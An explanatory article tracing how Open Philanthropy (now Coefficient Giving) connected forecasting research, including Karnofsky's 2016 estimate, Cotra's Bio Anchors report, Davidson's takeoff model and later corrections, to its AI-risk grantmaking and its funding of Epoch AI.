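# How Open Philanthropy's forecasting work connects to its grants on AI risk

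## Why a funder of AI safety wanted forecasts, 2015 to 2018

Open Philanthropy is a philanthropic funder and adviser in San Francisco that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Most of the money it gives has come from Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* explains that the organization worked primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures for most of its history. When it changed its name to reflect its work with other donors, it reported giving more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

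Open Philanthropy's work on risks from advanced AI started in 2015 with a short overview of the field, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), and a contribution to a request for proposals (a funder's public description of the work it wants to pay for) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Over the following decade, Open Philanthropy also made forecasts and paid others to make them, some about AI and many about other matters. The connection between the two goes back to a number that Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, published in May 2016.

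### The 2016 estimate

Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which a system could meet in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might. A system could meet any of these conditions without matching people at everything. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance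 grantmaking so far* (2020) defined the term more briefly, as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, by 2036, at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%.

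Surveys of experts played only a small part in this. In the survey Karnofsky considered most useful, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2014, AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought, and that people who take part in such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. Trends in computer hardware were not much more useful.

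Open Philanthropy gave more weight to long discussions with three technical advisors: Dario Amodei (who now leads the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other early-career researchers listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI systems could not yet. The list did not seem especially long, and no problem on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Together, the group's views suggested a probability of 10% or more.

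This is thin evidence, as Karnofsky acknowledged. The three advisors were friends, the group was not representative of the field, and the conversations behind the number were mostly undocumented. But the procedure would have produced a lower figure if the list of problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisors had given lower odds. Karnofsky also gave another speculative technology, stem-cell meat that could compete with ordinary meat, no more than a 5% chance over the same period. Nine years later, Berger and Oehlsen recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the estimate had felt very bold at the time, and they counted it among early views that now looked accurate or even conservative.

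### What a date changes for a funder

A foundation can keep its money invested and give it away later, when it knows more. Waiting is less attractive if transformative AI is near, because money left unspent when the technology arrives can no longer help anyone prepare for it. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky called a twenty-year window "urgent" for a philanthropist, arguing that philanthropy often works by supporting the slow growth of organizations and fields. In 2016, few grants were ready to make and senior staff time was scarcer than funding, so Open Philanthropy's early commitment to AI consisted largely of staff time.

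The expected arrival date of transformative AI also affects which grants a funder should make. A doctoral scholarship that starts in 2016 produces a trained researcher in the early 2020s, who then needs some years to do useful work, so it is a better grant if transformative AI comes in 2040 than if it comes in 2023. Technical research on current systems is more likely to be relevant if transformative AI comes soon. Karnofsky had once thought that AI methods would change so much before then that such safety research would be irrelevant, but a real chance of arrival within twenty years weakened this argument. The plan for 2016 included both quick grants to existing groups and slower investments in fellowships and other "pipeline building". The grants that followed leaned toward the slower kind. Berger and Oehlsen describe early support for academic research, new institutions and the training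 of talent.

Forecasts also mattered for deciding what share of funding AI should get relative to other causes. Open Philanthropy compares causes by their importance, how neglected they are and how much a funder can achieve, and the probability of transformative AI directly affects the first. Karnofsky judged the stakes high enough to outweigh the discount for only a 10% chance that the work would matter within twenty years. If the chance had been negligible, AI would have stayed on the list of causes, but with a lower priority.

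The 2016 figure was much more useful for that last question than for the others. It gave only a lower bound on the probability of transformative AI by a single date, and Karnofsky thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a hundred years away. A funder choosing between a five-year program and a twenty-five-year one needs to know how the probability is spread over the years, and nobody at Open Philanthropy had yet tried to work that out in public. Karnofsky dealt with this uncertainty by preferring grants that would be useful in many scenarios over grants that depended on precise predictions. That is a sensible hedge, but it also limits how much any forecast can affect grant decisions.

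### Who made the forecasts and who paid for them

Three bodies of work grew up around forecasting at Open Philanthropy, with different purposes and different budgets.

Worldview investigations are research that Open Philanthropy's staff do themselves, rather than fund through grants, on large questions that affect where the money should go. The 2016 estimate is an early example. Karnofsky wrote it with help from Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst, who reviewed the surveys, the hardware trends and the record of past AI forecasts. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson later wrote the best-known reports of this kind. The work was closely connected to budget decisions. At Open Philanthropy, Cotra worked on both AI timelines and the expected returns to funding different causes, according to Redwood Research's profile of her as a board member. But when Open Philanthropy listed these reports under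 its AI focus area in October 2024, it added that it had no "institutional view" on AI and that staff often disagreed.

Open Philanthropy's AI program, the staff and budget for its grants on AI risk, paid outsiders to study the future of AI. Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts, a research group that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, $32,000 in 2016 and $100,000 in 2018. It classed these and all its later grants to the group under its AI focus area. The AI program also paid for work by the economist Robin Hanson in 2016. Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus, a general forecasting website where users give probabilities for future events, $100,000 for work on the future of machine learning, and classed that contract under AI as well. The AI program later supported the research group Epoch AI too.

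Grants for judgmental forecasting had a different aim, to improve how people predict anything. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* dates these grants from 2015. In December of that year, staff contacted Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and the resulting $500,000 grant was awarded in March 2016. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* describes it as a one-off grant outside every existing focus area. Tetlock wanted pundits and policy experts to turn vague claims into numbers, such as those in the dispute over the Affordable Care Act. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted a further $1.55 million for a system to improve reasoning in groups.

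Open Philanthropy's work on forecasting and its work on AI risk are easy to conflate because they shared staff and some ideas. Muehlhauser reviewed the literature for the 2016 estimate, investigated the 2017 grant to Tetlock and later led the work on AI governance. His team also handled the general forecasting grants until forecasting became a separate program in 2024 (Tereick 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*). That program closed in March 2026. Karnofsky listed Tetlock's research among the things staff were studying to refine their views on AI timelines.

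### How to score a judgment

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of events that statistics alone cannot predict, then scoring the estimates against what happened. Tetlock became known for scoring some 28,000 predictions about politics and economics that 284 experts made between 1984 and 2003. The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance. In a later tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community, Tetlock's team found that an hour of training improved forecasts, that forecasters did better when they shared information in teams, and that the best 2% stayed ahead year after year.

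The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many events, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, while one who always says 70%, when the events happen 70% of the time, averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

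The average depends on two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

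### Staff predictions about their own grants

According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, staff began recording numerical forecasts about their grants in early 2016 to make explicit the predictions already implicit in their decisions. For the first Tetlock grant, they gave a 50% chance that his project would convert at least five more vague claims by pundits into numbers by the end of 2016.

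According to Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022), the internal write-up that recommends a grant has an optional section where the investigator can record predictions, each with a probability, an outcome and a date. Typical predictions are about whether a grantee will hire certain staff, open offices in new countries or deserve a renewal. After the grant is approved, the predictions go into a database, and the investigator later marks them true or false, usually when the grant comes up for renewal.

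By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and investigators had marked 743 as true or false. The table groups the 743 by stated confidence, and its last column is calculated from the counts.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
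| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Staff were well calibrated except at the highest confidence level, where they were overconfident, although the table has only eight predictions at that level. Their average Brier score was 0.217, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Untrained participants in the first year of Tetlock's tournament scored about the same, 0.21, though they answered different questions and could revise their answers. Resolution was the weak point, at 0.037 on a scale that runs to 0.25, probably because about half the predictions were between 40% and 70%, which is safe but not very informative. Prieto adds that investigators produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and doubts that more effort would be worth the time.

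These numbers need some caution because the person who wrote a prediction usually also scored it, and may have chosen easy questions or resolved doubtful cases kindly. The scored predictions were also not a random sample, since many overdue ones were waiting for a renewal. Accuracy also doesn't show that the predictions influenced any grant. When asked about this in comments on the study, Prieto was unsure but guessed that decision-makers treated them as one piece of evidence among others. Investigators enter the predictions in a document that already recommends the grant, so the predictions seem better suited to learning afterward than to choosing grants. GiveWell (2024) checked the 198 of its own 660 grant forecasts that had resolved, and called its score reasonable but saw a lot of work still to do on the exercise.

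The study provides almost no evidence about long-range AI forecasts. Nearly half the predictions had horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more. Prieto found no clear loss of accuracy at the longer horizons, but suspects that staff avoided distant questions that seemed hopeless, which someone estimating when transformative AI will arrive cannot do. The subject matter also differs, since knowing whether a grantee will hire two analysts is little help in judging the pace of machine learning. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at older forecasting exercises with horizons of ten years or more and also found it hard to learn much from them, partly because the forecasts were often too imprecise to judge.

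The 2016 estimate would be hard to score even in 2036, because "at least 10%" is a range. Read as a flat 10%, it would score 0.81 if transformative AI had arrived and 0.01 if it had not. Neither score would be much evidence of the forecaster's calibration, which can be judged only over many forecasts. Tetlock had proposed a way around this two months before Karnofsky published the number. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016), he advised staff to break a distant question into nearer ones, and to list what they would expect to see within a year or two if AI were advancing fast enough to disrupt labor markets, such as driverless Ubers by the end of 2017. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of this nearer kind from Metaculus, on 111 questions about AI progress with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus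 AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had resolved by June 2023.

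## In-house forecasts of transformative AI, 2019 to 2023, and how they have fared

Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, set out to estimate how the probability of transformative AI is spread over the years, which the 2016 estimate had left open. She worked on this mainly from May 2019 to July 2020 and posted a 169-page draft, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were very much in flux. Most people call the report "Bio Anchors".

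Modeling when transformative AI will arrive requires a more precise definition than "as important as the Industrial Revolution". In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described it as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Her report estimates when the computation needed to train such software will become affordable, and treats that date as a guide to when the software will arrive. Epoch AI explained the focus on computation in a 2022 guide to the report. Many deep learning algorithms were decades old but became competitive only when researchers got more computing power, and performance seemed to improve predictably with scale. Computation is also easy to count, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

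### How much computation training would take

Nobody in 2020 knew how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has several reasonable answers, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | What it assumes training requires | Central estimate, in FLOP | Weight |
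|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 35%, shared with long horizon |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
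| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 35%, shared with short horizon |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors count computation directly. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. The neural network anchors, which carry most of the weight, take more steps. They start with a network that does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain does, where a second of experience is the amount of data a person takes in during one second (three or four words, for a reader). The computation needed for training is then

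FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points.

The number of data points comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's size and the data it needs. The middle term is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. One sentence is enough for a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, while a model that learns to run research projects might need months. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the report, and it accounts for most of the hundred-thousandfold difference between the short and long versions. The genome anchor uses the same formula with fewer parameters and a long horizon.

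### When someone could afford it

Three trends determine how soon that much computation becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would rise sharply until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, a cap she based on projects such as the Manhattan Project. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years.

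The figure for algorithms came mainly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate. She argued that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody had yet trained a transformative model and so could not try to reduce the computation it needed.

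Together, these assumptions gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's best guess was about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative settings gave 2% by 2036 and a median of 2090, while her aggressive settings gave 45% and 2040. Her best guess supported Karnofsky's 2016 claim of at least 10% by 2036, but her conservative estimate did not.

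Other Open Philanthropy reports on related questions include Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), and Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (both 2021). Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, that Cotra's forecast was the most informative he knew of, with caveats. It was also close to what AI researchers expected. In *Where AI forecasting stands today*, he interpreted a survey of them as implying about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 50% by 2060.

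### The 2022 update

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She put its probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

The most important reason was that Cotra had lowered the bar for what a model would need to do. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. A model that only has to write and test code gets quick feedback, so short horizons also looked more plausible. Cotra also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Finally, deep learning had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled.

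She kept the slow trend in algorithmic efficiency as her starting point, although she expected growing investment, and perhaps AI itself, to speed up research. One reader, whose doubt later proved justified, asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled only every two and a half years, since newer data seemed to show it doubling every year.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's 2020 model, hardware and algorithms improve at set rates. Davidson built a model in which AI systems that can do part of the research speed up progress, which produces systems that can do more of the research.

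*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) defines takeoff speed as the time it takes to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from automating the tasks and could do it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does those tasks. Actual automation may come later than these milestones, which measure only what AI could do. Davidson concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the world would already be changing dramatically.

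Davidson's calculation divides a distance by a speed, both measured in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. His best guess for the distance is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), but he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. The evidence is indirect. Comparing OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggests about five orders of magnitude, while comparing brain sizes suggests about two. If people do all the research, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so covering the distance takes eight years. A fuller model with more bottlenecks raises this to about twelve years, and adding AI's own contribution to the research lowers it to about five.

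Davidson explains that contribution with an example from economics. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and double their output on each of those tasks. Output grows further if AI does more of its half than people did, but the human half increasingly limits the total. With his preferred settings, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and at most 1/(1 − *x*)³. Output therefore rises to between 1.25 and 2 times its original level at 20% automation, and between 4 and 64 times at 75%. The same applies to research, which is why progress in the model speeds up most sharply near the end.

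Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, then informally adjusted the results to account for what the model leaves out. The table gives the length of the interval from 20% to 100%.

| Chance that the interval is shorter | In the simulations | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
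| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson's own range is wider at both ends, because a sudden jump in capabilities could make takeoff very fast, while delays in gathering data and deploying AI could slow it down. He called these probabilities "massively in flux". Even so, a median of three years leaves little time for a funder that waits for obvious economic effects from AI before building up a field. Davidson also expected AI to take less than another year to go from matching human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks, his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), to far surpassing them.

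The feedback loop also brings the expected date forward. With Cotra's distribution for the computation required, Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than Cotra's own median.

### What later data showed

It is too early to score a median of 2043 or 2050, but the inputs can already be checked. Scott Alexander reviewed them in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He found that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computation, so they had more or less foreseen the boom in data centers. They were far off on algorithms, assuming improvement of about 30% a year when Epoch AI's data put it at about 200%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this led them to expect effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew about 10.7-fold.

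A simplified calculation, not taken from the report, illustrates how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose a transformative model needs 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 12 orders of magnitude more. Growth of 3.6-fold a year adds log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 0.556 orders of magnitude annually, so the gap closes in 12 / 0.556 ≈ 22 years, around 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold a year adds 1.03 orders of magnitude annually, so the gap closes in about 12 years, around 2032.

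Alexander traces the error to Cotra's reliance on the image-classifier study. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching a 2012 classifier was an easy task. Cotra had acknowledged that, of the four main parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

Alexander took his figures from *Takeoff speeds update*, a check of Davidson's model that John Crox published in February 2025, and reported that using Epoch AI's numbers moves the model's date for AGI to 2030. Crox compares growth of about 12-fold a year with an original assumption of about 2.5-fold, which is close to what Cotra's trends imply for the years after 2025. In his check, however, putting the faster growth into the model moves full automation only from 2040 to late 2034.

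The rest of the shift comes from Crox's judgment of how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could already automate. Crox chose 2.5%, within a range of 1% to 10%, and admitted that such estimates are hard to ground in data. If 2.5% is right, full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP of effective compute, far less than the 10³⁶ Davidson had assumed. This change alone gives 2032, and combining it with the corrected growth rates gives late 2028. Crox then allowed for limits on spending and averaged several scenarios to arrive at 2030, with a range from 2026 to 2035. The corrected growth rates are solid evidence that the original dates were too late, but the 2030 figure depends about as much on a guess about automation as on those rates.

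Some evidence supported the guess. In November 2024, the independent evaluator METR found that leading models matched human researchers on AI research tasks that took about four hours, although people outperformed the models when given more time. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI disagreed about when AI would automate much of their work, but expected it to automate software engineering first.

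Davidson's feedback loop is harder to check than the growth rates. Alexander thought in February 2026 that it had barely begun to have effects, so it cannot explain why progress had outpaced the forecasts up to then. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from 2026, assesses what AI can do in software engineering and revises an earlier expectation that progress in 2026 would be a little slower than in 2025. It now expects clearly faster progress, partly because more useful AI speeds up AI research. This is an informed judgment that fits Davidson's model, but measuring the loop would require separating AI's help from the simultaneous growth in computing power and staff.

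### The critics

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the best-known criticism of Cotra's method, was published long before these data. It compared the method to a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated how much computation the brain performs, projected that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and concluded that human-level AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive when he predicted.

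Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that the date of transformative AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. He said that only the first follows a steady trend, and that not knowing either one of the others would ruin the forecast. He thought the brain was little help in estimating the computing power required, because evolution had to work with slow, noisy neurons, and a good designer could get the same results with fewer operations. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that he saw the biological anchors report as a tool for informing timelines, and that its resemblance to past failures did little to undermine it.

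Alexander's verdict on this dispute is mixed. He read Yudkowsky as predicting a new paradigm that no trend in algorithms could capture, and saw no such paradigm by early 2026. But he accepts Yudkowsky's argument that if existing methods needed until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first, so the date should be earlier either way. Yudkowsky's predictions are hard to score because he gave few numbers. In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander could cite only a half-serious even-odds bet on 2030.

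The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model depended mostly on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law. As Alexander recounts it, Nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks the main objection was wrong and the aside was right, since a model with many parts had depended on one or two weakly supported numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra used fixed values for these rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

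Alexander still defends much of the report. Progress did come from scaling up computation, and he argues that the strange anchors hardly matter because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. But a stable average can still be wrong. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement by five orders of magnitude, his model's median date moved from 2043 to 2034, about as far as any correction to the growth rates would move it. Crox's estimate also implies that the requirement was too high. If so, Cotra's report had two large errors, and faster algorithms explain only one.

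A LessWrong user replying to Alexander argued that averaging several estimates helps if each is a noisy measurement of the right quantity, but not if the process that produced them is disconnected from reality. The user saw the evolution anchor, whose total comes almost entirely from worms, as a reason to doubt the other anchors. The user also argued that a paradigm shift of sorts had taken place, because AI models now improve by computing for longer when they answer, which Cotra's model did not include. A commenter objected that this soon costs more than hiring people, so it changes the long-run trend less than it seems to.

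A commenter in that discussion also suggested that any bureaucracy can order a long report and get a conclusion that doesn't shock it. There is no direct evidence that this happened at Open Philanthropy. But in 2022 Cotra had described a similar pressure on herself to update slowly, because the further she moved from her original forecast, the less reasonable that forecast would look.

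## Forecasting paid for by the AI program, 2022 to 2025

Cotra and Davidson wrote their reports at Open Philanthropy, but their research did not directly inform its grant decisions. In an interview published in February 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Cotra described how Open Philanthropy used the research.

### How Open Philanthropy used its own research

Most of the demand for this research came from Karnofsky. Cotra said he had a lot of "drive and demand" for working out AI timelines, takeoff speeds and the ways AI could take over the world. He argued with her about the substance at length, as an academic supervisor would, but he never gave her a piece of a larger project and explained how it fitted in, so her work was "not integrated into a whole". She thinks that under different leaders, Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside group such as the Future of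 Humanity Institute to do this thinking. Karnofsky left in 2023, and the leadership's demand for such research "evaporated a little bit".

Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy for more than six years before she made a grant. Her first were emergency grants, about 50 in roughly six weeks, after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its foundation could no longer pay hundreds of people it had promised money. In late 2023 she took over the grants for technical research on AI safety. She said that from 2015 to 2022, most decisions about those grants had depended on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about safety. A forecast has little chance to influence decisions made that way.

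Cotra wanted to replace the rules of thumb with a detailed view of which research would reduce the risk and why. She also described the argument against doing this, which is that developing such a view takes months, during which little money goes out, and reasonable people still disagree at the end, so the funder supports a range of approaches anyway. Cotra sympathized with this argument but thought that the work changed the details of her decisions, for example by letting her help researchers find a better version of their idea. The remaining leaders had less background in AI than Karnofsky and less time to debate the question with her, so they let her try it without taking a position.

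This account fits what Open Philanthropy said in 2024, that it had no institutional view on AI. A funder that spreads its money among people who disagree does not need to settle on a date for transformative AI. Forecasts could still influence grants through the staff who believed them, but that influence is hard to trace.

After a four-month sabbatical, Cotra spent most of 2025 helping Emily Oehlsen, Open Philanthropy's president, who had also become director of its work on global catastrophic risks. They looked at what past grants had achieved, what the organization expected from AI and how those expectations shaped its strategy. Cotra said that this time she knew Oehlsen needed the answers and would use them. By her account, her research was most closely connected to the organization's strategy about five years after her report on biological anchors. She has since joined METR.

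Muehlhauser described a stronger connection in a comment printed in Epoch AI's impact report for 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026). He called AI timelines "a key crux" for Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking strategy, meaning a question whose answer could change the strategy. He added that staff had been working on an updated timelines analysis and often took parameter values from Epoch AI's reports. He did not name a grant that the analysis had changed, but his comment shows that the funder was using forecasting research it had paid for.

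### The grants to Epoch AI

Seven people founded Epoch AI in 2022 to study trends in machine learning and, according to *Announcing Epoch*, to improve forecasts of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy's AI program supported it from the start. Open Philanthropy classed the first grant, described in *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, and the next four in the table under risks from advanced AI. The later entries come from Epoch AI's *Our funding*, which lists donations of $70,000 or more.

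| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | Worldview investigations |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| February 2025 | $4,132,488 | General support over two years |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centers |
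| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The fourth date comes from Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, while Epoch AI dates the same amount to April 2024.

Open Philanthropy said the smaller 2023 grant was for "worldview investigations", its term for in-house research. It was now paying outsiders for some of that research, as Cotra thought different leaders would have done all along. Open Philanthropy said the larger grant that year was to help forecast both advanced AI and its economic effects.

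The grants add up to about $47.8 million, and the last one accounts for nearly half. That grant is more than four times what Epoch AI spent in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving made it half a year after closing its separate forecasting program, so the closure did not end its funding for measurements and forecasts of AI. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's donations for AI safety at $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026, so the 2026 grants to Epoch AI would be under 3% of that year's total.

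The two organizations also have personal ties. Epoch AI got its own board when it became independent of its fiscal sponsor in early 2025. By January 2026, Cotra and Davidson, whose forecasting errors Epoch's data had revealed, held two of the four seats.

### What Epoch AI measures

Epoch AI began by collecting data on AI models, including how much computation went into training them. It now also tracks chips and data centers. For the largest data centers, it uses satellite images and building permits to estimate computing capacity, power use and construction schedules. These estimates give early warning of how much computation developers will have. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. They also reported that the United States had received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since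 2022, and China about 10%.

Capabilities are harder to measure because a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it, and scores on different benchmarks are not directly comparable. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into one number. Epoch AI says the index helped it spot a possible acceleration in AI progress around April 2024.

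Epoch AI also builds forecasting models. In its GATE model, investment in AI hardware and research increases automation, which raises output and pays for more investment. This loop resembles the one in Davidson's takeoff model, extended to the whole economy. GATE can produce explosive growth, with more than a fifth of yearly output reinvested in AI, but Epoch AI says the model still needs calibration with real data before its predictions are realistic.

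Many of these measurements cover quantities that Cotra had to assume in 2020. They cannot settle how much computation a transformative model needs, which was the subject of much of the disagreement. But they make it less likely that a forecast will again depend on a single study of image classifiers.

The funder uses Epoch AI's data both publicly and in its internal analysis. When Berger and Oehlsen described how fast AI was advancing, they cited an Epoch AI estimate that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost about $200 billion. In 2025, a Federal Reserve note on AI competition and the International Energy Agency's report on energy and AI both cited Epoch AI's work. Epoch AI's staff briefed members of Congress, congressional aides and British officials. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German policy group, told Epoch AI that a report comparing Germany's computing capacity with other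 countries' relied heavily on its database and informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

Epoch AI picked these examples for its own impact report, so they are probably among the best it has. They are good evidence that people who advise or work in government read the data, but weaker evidence of its influence, since none of them shows a decision that would have gone differently without the data.

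### Does measuring AI help its developers?

Information about AI progress helps both people who want to speed it up and people who want to prepare for it. Two disputes in 2025 made this a practical problem for Epoch AI.

The first was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Leading models solved less than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, objected that contributors should have known this when deciding whether to take part, since their work might help build more capable AI. According to Fortune (2025), Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier.

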